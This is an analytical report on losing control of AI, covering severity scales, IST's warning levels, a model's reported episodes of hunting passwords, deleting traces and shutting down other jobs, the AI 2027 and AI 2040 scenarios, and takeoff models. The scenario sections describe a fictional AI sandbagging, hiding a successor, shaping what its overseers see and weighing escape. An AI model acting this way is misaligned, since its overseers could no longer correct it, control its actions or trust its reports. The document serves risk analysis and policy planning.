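The top score of 100, for extinction, is a convention. Stix and colleagues price extinction by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. If they had valued 8 billion lives at $5 million each, extinction would have scored 113. A third of the plotted scenarios end in extinction, which probably reflects the method more than the risk. They concede that extinction is unusually easy to price and so more likely to pass their test for concreteness.

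The scale also omits disempowerment short of extinction, even though two of the four extinction scenarios come from writers who were writing about disempowerment and regarded extinction as one form it could take. A future in which people survive but never again decide anything important would be as permanent as extinction.

Stix and colleagues call their taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp" in their summary of the work, and say its purpose is to give policymakers a vocabulary. They suggest other measures researchers could develop, such as rating how far each person's health or wellbeing has suffered. The three terms seem useful even without exact scores. A regulator can require a report for a deviation and an emergency plan for a bounded loss of control without knowing whether a scenario scores 84 or 89.

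Gruetzemacher uses no dollar figures and first sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The impossible scenarios include not only extinction but also lasting dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity, which Apollo's strict grade omits. The extremely costly scenarios are divided into three classes by the response they might need. Class 0 might need closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, Class 1 the shutdown of networks or computing facilities, and Class 2 the shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects.

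Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly", for instance if power stations have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. The same AI system could therefore cause a strict loss of control in one country's infrastructure and a bounded one in another's, so the grade depends on how well a country has prepared as well as on the AI.

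### Warning levels

Apollo's grades apply to harm that has happened or that someone has imagined. IST adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, in which analysts decide beforehand what signs to look for and then track which of them appear. It proposes seven indicators:

- Scheming: covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or operators, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control.
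- Deception: systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preserving behaviour: acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, after seeming to have learned the right one in training.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing alignment over the course of deployment.

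The levels depend on where these behaviours appear, how often and in what combinations. There are five of them above a baseline.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several studies pointing to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses; two or more indicators in the same system; signs becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
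| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures fail while harm occurs at scale, or a system pursues misaligned goals on its own with cascading effects |

The most important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. In an interview about the report, IST's Ritika Verma says the difference is whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but at Level 4 they may start to lose that ability. The report makes a stronger claim, that above Level 3 nobody can return the systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

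But the criteria mostly count incidents, and a count is a poor guide to reversibility. If a single agent copied its weights to unknown computers, that would be only Level 2, an isolated incident, even though it might be impossible to undo. Deception by a thousand chatbots would add far more to the count, even if one software update could fix it. The counts also have no time limit and aren't adjusted for how many people use AI, so the level could rise just because use had grown.

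It is also unclear whether an event must meet all the Level 4 criteria or just one. The database deletion was an isolated incident but did measurable harm, so it could belong at Level 2 or Level 4. Leaving this unresolved will cause arguments over classification when officials most need a decision.

IST does not say which level applies today, but its evidence rules out the lowest two, since it reports that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, academic research and real deployments. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, later applied the indicators to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Early versions had searched for passwords, deleted traces of their actions and, when told to end one job, shut down others as well. The article's table links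 the model to five of the seven indicators but assigns no level. Five would more than meet the indicator requirement for Level 4 if one model counts as one case, but might not if each episode is a separate case. Most of the serious episodes involved versions that Anthropic never released, and the criteria don't make clear whether use inside a company counts as testing or production.

IST acknowledges that by the time anyone declares Level 4, the systems may already be in use at scale and acting faster than people can respond. Prevention therefore depends on taking action at the lower levels, when officials have the least reason to do anything expensive.

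### Measuring what people can no longer do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by Chin, Chiodo and their co-authors, defines control by what people can do rather than by how AI behaves. People have control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not certain to come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control even if every AI system stayed obedient, because they could still lose the ability to get what they need.

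They break control into four requirements, each of which can fail:

1. People must be able to set goals and change them. A group that can no longer agree on anything has lost this, and so has one that gives up after its first failure.
2. They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Sensing can fail because the information arrives late, deciding because of paralysis, and intervening because the action comes at the wrong time or place.
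3. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, a condition that the paper calls requisite variety. Speed and reach count here as well as force.
4. The parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit together. A hospital whose purchasing software cuts costs by cancelling the medicines its doctors need does not meet this condition.

This approach suits slow cases better than a price does. The email assistant case was a failure of sensing. In the story, the assistant's creators measured how much people used it and later wished they had asked users how they felt about their email. Readers couldn't infer that remedy from a cost of $6.3 billion a year. The approach also identifies things to measure: whether staff can detect a fault, how long they take to agree on a response, and whether they can still do the work themselves.

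The main objection is that the definition covers too much, since a drought or a bad government can also stop a farmer from achieving a goal. The paper accepts this and says that losses of control in its sense have existed for a long time. The definition therefore cannot replace a threshold in a law about AI emergencies. Another worry is that if people stopped wanting what they could no longer have, they would achieve all their remaining goals and seem to be in control. The paper partly answers this by treating damage to how people set goals as a separate loss, but an investigator would still need some record of what people used to want.

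### Grades of harm and phases in time

A grade describes how much harm an event does, while a phase describes what AI systems have gained and what people can still do about it. The two often differ, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Grade of harm | Phase | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database | Deviation | Deployment | Withdraw its access and restore a backup |
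| An agent hides copies of itself on rented computers and does nothing else | None yet | Entrenchment | Find and remove the copies |
| A faulty AI halts a country's ports for a month, until engineers replace it | Bounded | Deployment | Switch to manual work and replace the system |
| People live comfortably but can never again overrule the AI systems that govern them | None on a scale of costs | Disempowerment | Nothing |

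The second case and Apollo's state of vulnerability are both easy to overlook, and neither gets a grade until something goes wrong. Anyone who waits for the grade to rise will act after the easiest interventions have stopped working.

By definition, people can contain a bounded loss of control but not a strict one, so nobody can assign either grade until they know how the event ends. In the scenario of the security AI, engineers eventually take the systems offline and recover slowly. During the first week, they could not have known whether their case was bounded or strict, so the grade could not have helped them decide whether to keep trying. Gruetzemacher's distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" is useful for planning beforehand but has the same weakness during a crisis.

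A phase is more useful to a responder because it points to the measures that may still work. But it does not indicate how much harm is at stake, which a government also needs to know when deciding whether to cut off a region's internet.

Control can also weaken before any harm occurs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that control systems often decay while nothing is going wrong, because organisations grow complacent and operators' understanding falls out of date. Eventually some trigger exposes several weaknesses at once. Regular audits of the controls could reveal the decay in the years before it causes any damage.

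## Decision points in published scenarios

Anyone who writes a detailed scenario about losing control of AI has to decide who acts, what they know and when it becomes too late. A stage model or severity scale can leave these questions open. The answers are guesses, but they show where people who have thought hard about the problem believe human choice still matters, and what they expect would make it hard to choose well.

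*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known published scenario. It runs in steps from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence and beyond. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team first wrote a "race" ending, in which AI kills almost everyone, then went back to one decision in the story and wrote a "slowdown" ending from there.

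### The vote in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each generation of its AI to build the next. By September 2027, it runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year's worth of ordinary progress in AI algorithms every week. Agent-4's goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and it is secretly working on a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

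OpenBrain has some evidence of this. An older model testing Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to it improves its results on some safety research tasks. Noise should worsen performance, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team has also built deliberately misaligned models and found that its methods could not reliably detect or fix them.

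But all of this has an innocent explanation. The probes often give false alarms, a system that does safety research has reason to think about takeovers, and experiments on other models can't establish Agent-4's goals. The safety team asks to suspend Agent-4 even though nobody has caught it doing anything terrible. Managers hesitate because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

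In October, someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. The evidence and the rival's position are the same in both, so humanity's fate depends on how two members vote.

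After the vote to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but its goals stay the same. In November, Agent-4 completes its successor, Agent-5, which is so good at office politics that it can arrange what evidence the committee sees. *AI 2027* describes December 2027, less than three months after the vote, as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The killing starts in mid-2030, after two and a half years in which people get richer and trust AI more every week.

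Agent-5 does not attempt a coup in December because people could probably still cut its power. But the officials who could order this are no longer willing to, because they rely on Agent-5 for advice and see no reason to do without it. The time to notice, which is part of the response delay, has therefore become infinite.

In the slowdown ending, the committee starts by locking the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, a much smaller step than a shutdown. The copies then have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from previous weeks and ask each one the same questions. The isolated copies can't agree on a story, and their contradictory answers finally convince OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

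This seems to me the wrong way round only if one thinks that proof must come before action.

The committee restricted Agent-4 on suspicion alone, and the restriction then produced the evidence for a shutdown. A measure that is easy to impose and undo can be worth taking for what it reveals, even if it doesn't solve the problem.

OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It is much less capable than Agent-4, speeding up AI research 20-fold rather than 70-fold. To protect the company's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry, to transfer computing power to OpenBrain from five American rivals. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

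All this delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. By then, AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments that people rely on. The researchers know that if they have made a mistake, they will find out too late. Even if they haven't, a small committee now controls the most powerful technology in the world. *AI 2027* does not recommend this path, but presents it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point.

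### Earlier and cheaper choices

By October, every option has serious drawbacks. In January, Agent-2 had tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, so a one-month pause would have set the company back three months of ordinary progress. At September's 50-fold pace, the same pause would set it back more than four years. AI 2027 projects that diminishing returns would set in quickly at such speeds, so the four-year figure is too high, but a pause in January would clearly have lost less progress.

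In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The company decides not to release it to the public but keeps using it for AI research, which makes the later systems possible.

In February, the President receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain, and chooses to add security requirements to a defence contract. Before the requirements can help, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in less than two hours. Better security would not have reduced misalignment, but it would probably have left DeepCent further behind. Eight months later, the main argument against suspending Agent-4 is how close DeepCent is to OpenBrain.

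The most important early choice in AI 2027 may be OpenBrain's decision in March to adopt a design that lets its AI reason in long strings of numbers instead of written English. This makes the AI more capable, but researchers can no longer check its reasoning by reading it. AI 2027 says that if AI systems kept reasoning mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be considerably more optimistic. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to readable reasoning after months of depending on systems without it.

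Other decisions reduce the number of people who might raise the alarm. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute never hears about the important systems that are used only internally. In May, new security rules push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety because they are seen as potential whistleblowers.

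In AI 2027, officials and the company OpenBrain agree in August to set up an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. A month later, suspicious signs appear, and OpenBrain holds a series of tense meetings. A shutdown system helps little unless people have also agreed on what evidence would justify using it.

None of these choices was easy at the time. In March, nobody had evidence of a hostile system, and a company that kept its AI readable would have slowed itself down in a race. By October there was evidence, but acting on it meant giving up far more.

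### How much luck the slowdown needs

AI 2027 says it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4. In that case there would be no memo, leak or vote, and the last chance to make a useful decision would pass months earlier without anyone recognising it.

Critics who also fear losing control over AI find the race ending much more realistic than the slowdown ending. In the slowdown, politicians who are used to managing people have to accept that a misaligned AI needs more than closer supervision. Rival American companies have to cooperate in giving up their computing power, and a new training method has to work within weeks. The people who control the resulting AI must then choose not to use it to seize power.

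The most serious objection is that Agent-4 puts up so little resistance. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could have hidden a way to escape, let a rival steal its weights, or leaked damaging information about committee members who wanted to stop it. Locking its shared memory would take planning, coding and testing, and it is hard to see how staff could do all that without alerting Agent-4.

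AI 2027 responds that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but less skilled at politics, and that the committee might lock the memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. Trying to escape would also be risky, because people would react far more harshly to an escape attempt than to lies about research. None of these tactics came up in the project's tabletop exercises, though AI 2027 concedes that the players may have lacked imagination. It also accepts that a politically skilled Agent-4 would make the slowdown less likely.

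These replies show that the slowdown is possible, which is enough for the authors' purpose. But if the critics are right about Agent-4, the branch point comes too late. The last decision humans could count on would be whether to let Agent-4 guard the network, and OpenBrain made that decision before the red flags had reached the people in charge.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) starts from the world of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only one month behind, and it does not assume that OpenBrain can simply shut Agent-4 down. Discovering the problem with Agent-4 therefore helps much less, because the company has half as much time to pause before its competitors catch up and can't be sure that a pause would work.

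### How the dates have moved

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI that matches people at most mental work, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. A July 2025 update to their forecast pushed its median back by a year and a half. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, give Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches a roughly comparable point in August 2027.

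A later start gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't lengthen the window after the decisive vote, which depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research. AI 2027 estimates that the developments it describes for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. If the same factor applied to the three months after the vote, the window would last between about two and a half weeks and fifteen months.

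### *AI 2040* and the problem of turning back

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project describes "Plan A", a scenario it recommends but does not predict, though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen contrasts a transition of perhaps a decade with one of a single year.

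In Plan A, the decision falls to a US president in 2028 or 2029. By then, alarming developments have convinced the government that events are out of its control, writes the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The government proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The scenario assumes that America chooses wisely, but it is meant to show every other country behaving as it would in real life.

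According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A has four principles:

1. Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.
2. Make AI research public, while keeping customers' conversations private.
3. Spread AI widely, so that no company or government has a monopoly on it.
4. Keep the progress reversible, so that if the deal fails, the world returns to roughly where it was before.

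To enforce the deal, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. But the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, a president who first orders it in 2029 will probably get it after AI has taken over AI research. Developing it now is therefore a separate decision from making the deal, and would cost much less.

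AI continues to advance under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when both countries pause at the level of the best human experts. They use those systems for alignment research inside heavily guarded data centres. The pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved, but Alexander doubts that the deal would hold for many decades. Arms-control treaties tend to break down, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might eventually train a dangerous system on them.

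#### Why a pause can make a later race faster

The fourth principle deals with a problem that the other three create. Companies keep building data centres during the pause, so if the deal collapses, everyone resumes the race with far more computing power than before, and the postponed intelligence explosion happens much faster.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts numbers on this. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After *k* tenfold increases, then:

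> speed-up = 5<sup>*k*</sup>

In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would be 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, taking less than a day.

In the scenario, the solution is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres. America builds most of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the rival government. If either side breaks the deal, the other cuts off the messages and destroys the data centres, which should return both countries to something like their earlier computing power.

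Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, doubts this for three reasons. A government might take days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over or the cheat could have copied its weights elsewhere. Destroying the data centres might also take too long, especially if the cheat had prepared to defend them. And the wronged government might decide not to destroy them.

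The third and most troubling doubt is that fear of retaliation would protect a government that cheats. As in nuclear deterrence, each side would hold back from attacking, because a government that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since it has a little over half as much computing power as America in 2040 but would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost their new data centres.

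The attacker would also have to destroy robots and chip factories, because they could quickly replace whatever was lost in the data centres. By then, they make up most of the physical economy. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. People would be living on what AI produces, so the deal would preserve the means to turn AI off, but doing so would be almost unbearable. This dependence would entrench AI even if every AI system behaved perfectly.

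Even if the hardware were reversed, companies would already have published years of research on algorithms, including techniques that the deal bans them from using, and nobody could make their rivals forget it. Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of limiting new chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more data centres if that proved safer, whereas destroying ones that people already rely on would be much harder. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that large models with readable reasoning may be safer than small ones without it.

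#### The odds, and the small-lab objection

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve the alignment problem in time. The numbers are judgements, but they show that the authors regard Plan A as the best of several bad options.

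Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement object that controlling large data centres isn't enough. If researchers can still publish freely, a small lab might find a learning method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspections of large data centres would miss it, and destroying data centres would not stop it. These critics want restrictions on the research itself.

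Kokotajlo replies that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. If secrecy meant that only the two governments knew of an efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden leaps that need little computing power have been rare, and that years of attempts to build more brain-like AI have failed.

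That record is reassuring about any particular year, but less so about a pause of a decade or more, during which very capable AI systems would be helping with the research. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about a related danger, secret projects, and that substantial uncertainty remains.

People may also fail to act on what the monitoring shows. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in Plan A's own examples of failure, the monitoring usually works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or decision-makers approve a safety argument because they want to believe it. OpenBrain's committee makes much the same mistake in the race ending, with worse evidence and less time.

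### Comparing the branch points

| Scenario and date | Who decides | Evidence at the time | Lever | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | OpenBrain | No sign of a hostile system | Keep the AI's reasoning readable | Six months until the first red flags |
| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | Committee of ten | Circumstantial | Restrict or suspend Agent-4 | Under three months |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, April 2028 | OpenBrain and the committee | Tests written mostly by AI | Hold back the first superintelligence | Almost none |
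| *AI 2027*, if nobody catches Agent-4 | Nobody | None that anyone notices | Suspend Agent-4 | Runs out unseen |
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | OpenBrain | Agent-4 is known to be misaligned | A shutdown that may not work | Rivals are one month behind |
| *AI 2040*, 2028 or 2029 | US and Chinese governments | Alarming events, but no proof | Verified deal | One to two years |
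| *AI 2040*, if the deal fails in 2033 | The government that detects cheating | A detected violation | Destroy data centres | About two weeks |
| *AI 2040*, if the deal fails in 2040 | The government that detects cheating | A detected violation | Destroy data centres | Less than a day |

In the scenarios in the table, decision-makers have the most time to act when the evidence of misalignment is weakest. If they wait for proof, they will usually have to act within weeks or months, and the system may have prepared for them.

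This pattern means less than it might seem to, because the scenarios are far from independent. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Alexander worked on both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, and *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* is a deliberate variation on *AI 2027*. Other groups that write scenarios also know this work. The think tank CFG, for example, discusses a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 in its review of earlier exercises. When such authors agree that the window is short, they may be repeating a shared assumption about how quickly AI can improve itself.

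The form of a story also affects which decision points it includes. A close vote in a crisis is easier to write, and more interesting to read, than ten years in which thousands of managers each hand over a little more work. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious scene in which someone could have said no, and scenario writers may leave it out for that reason alone. People who expect AI to go well, or to improve slowly, also have less reason to write detailed stories about losing control of it.

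The details of these scenarios are more useful than the points on which they agree. Lawfare's podcast describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a proposal by working through how it would unfold, step by step. Plan A had to specify where the data centres would stand and who could destroy them, so Forethought could ask whether any government would order their destruction. A general call for a reversible pause would not have exposed that weakness.

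## How long windows last in models of AI takeoff

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both rest on an assumption about how fast AI would improve once it did the research. Takeoff models put that assumption into equations, so anyone can change a number and see how the dates change. The models track research but have no variable for human control, so using their results to estimate how long humans could still reverse a loss of control requires further assumptions.

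### The feedback loop

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. This loop would speed up indefinitely if every improvement took the same amount of work, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the problem to whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips stays the same.

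The answer depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total effort spent on it doubles once. If *S* is the quality of the software and *R* is the total effort so far, then in suitable units:

> *S* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research each month, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of *S* then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The doublings get faster if *r* is above one and slower if it is below one, though even then progress never stops.

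The table starts from an invented first doubling of six months.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The tenth alone takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 20 months | 8 days |
| 1 | As long as the last | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 12 years | 2.4 years |

Nobody could tell these cases apart during the first six months. The next doubling would take about four months in the top row and seven in the bottom one, a difference that could be easy to miss with rough measurements. In the top row, anyone who set response times by the first doubling would eventually be planning for a process more than 20 times slower than the real one.

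With *r* above one, the equation implies infinite progress within a finite time, which is impossible. Better software can only get a limited amount out of the chips it runs on, so even the fastest loop must eventually slow down. A takeoff model also needs an estimate of how far away that limit is.

### What the main models predict

In 2023, Tom Davidson built an influential early model for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. It started with an estimate of the computing power needed to train human-level AI using 2020 algorithms, then accounted for growth in spending, better algorithms and help from AI. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

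The model originally predicted full automation around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* moved the date to around 2030, partly by using newer figures in which effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The revised model is now mainly of historical interest, but the ten-year shift shows how much these dates depend on a model's assumptions.

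Davidson later moved to the research institute Forethought and, with Tom Houlden, studied the narrower question of how far AI could get by improving software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a chance of about 60% that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Their main inputs are the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated that distance by interviewing people about possible improvements. Davidson has since accepted that the distance is far more uncertain than the model allowed, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

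The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers.
2. AI catches up in research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research.
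3. AI improves itself, perhaps as far as superintelligence. The project defines this as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The team runs the model many times with different parameter values. In the median run with Eli Lifland's values, improvements in taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. That corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8 in the simple equation above. In 38% of runs, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17% of all runs, doubling times shrink at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

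Takeoff can still happen in the other runs, because companies keep adding computing power, but it usually takes longer. After adjusting the results to allow for AI that also speeds up chip design and production, Lifland estimates a 30% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it follows within three. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more.

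The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made two changes with opposite effects on takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project had assumed that a better algorithm helps as soon as someone discovers it, but a company must first train a new model with it. Including the training time makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The other change speeds up takeoff, because an early, unpublished evaluation suggested that research taste is improving faster than Lifland had assumed. Another member of the team suspects that the takeoff model still misses some steps that must happen one after another, and therefore gives each run a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months.

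In this model, a fast takeoff depends more on AI's research taste than on anything else. Yet Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly that taste improves. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and for now he expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than better parameter estimates. The probabilities above are best read as considered opinions informed by calculation.

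### What could slow the loop

#### Chips and experiments

A company that gained a million AI researchers overnight would still have the same chips. AI research often requires training models to see what happens, so the company could soon have more ideas than it could test. This is the strongest reason to expect a slow takeoff. The AI Futures Project accounts for it in its model, where further gains in coding matter less and less as more experiments wait for chips.

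AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by wasting fewer experiments. Lifland estimates that the best human researchers get about four times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and AI might do much better than that. A company with almost unlimited labour could also move to research that needs more thinking and less computing. The 38% of runs that accelerate are roughly those in which these gains outweigh the shortage of chips.

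*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops in AI progress. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, and run factories that make more chips. The two chip loops are slower because they involve building things, but the added computing power might restart a software loop a few years after it faded.

#### Physical work

AI can't run an economy without machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how quickly it could get them, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder calculates that if robots and AI did all the work, the economy could use most of its output to build more factories, machines and robots, and could double in size about once a year. With construction delays included, each doubling would still take well under two years.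 Binder assumes no new technology.

The start would be much slower. The world has few capable robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them, so total output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but that number has been doubling every six months. At that rate, production would reach 500,000 a year after about two and a half years, and would then run short of high-precision gears unless suppliers expanded.

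Some economists would object that a few tasks will always need people. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This seems right for factory work, where people can retrain, but less so for tasks that need a licence, a signature or a neighbour's consent. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out, but doubts that every country would refuse the profits for long.

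A fast takeoff in software is possible despite these physical limits, so AI would probably become far better than people at planning and research while it still depended on power stations and factories that people ran.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The loop has already started, but estimates of its strength vary widely. In the *Q2.5* update, the AI Futures Project measures it by "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the project subtracts 1 and extrapolates what remains. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of the excess every five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. If *u* is today's uplift, then:

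> months until an automated coder = 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 / (*u* − 1))

The table keeps the rest of Kokotajlo's assumptions and changes only the starting point.

| Current uplift | Basis | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a study by METR, which tests AI systems | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |

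METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. The figures from Anthropic's staff are probably too high. Kokotajlo also takes into account a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI speeds up AI research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7.

The growth rate is even less certain than the starting point. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But part of the rise could come from a change in method, because the earlier figure is the median answer of 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower.

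Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how quickly windows are shrinking. An engineer who writes code 20 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, so overall research speeds up by less than coding does.

### From research speed to windows

Meetings take roughly as long during a takeoff as before it, but AI advances much further in that time. If research runs *m* times as fast as before and a response takes *d* days, then before the response takes effect, AI makes as much progress as it used to make in *m* × *d* days. Here, *d* is 23 days, taken from the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

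Suppose also that a company's monitoring software works on AI systems up to one year more advanced than those it was built for, measured at the old rate of progress. The one-year figure is invented, but any real safeguard has some such limit.

| Speed of research | Old-rate progress during a 23-day response | How long the monitoring stays useful | Is 23 days quick enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 23 days | 365 days | Yes |
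| 3 times | 69 days | 122 days | Yes |
| 10 times | 230 days | 37 days | Yes, barely |
| 30 times | 690 days | 12 days | No |

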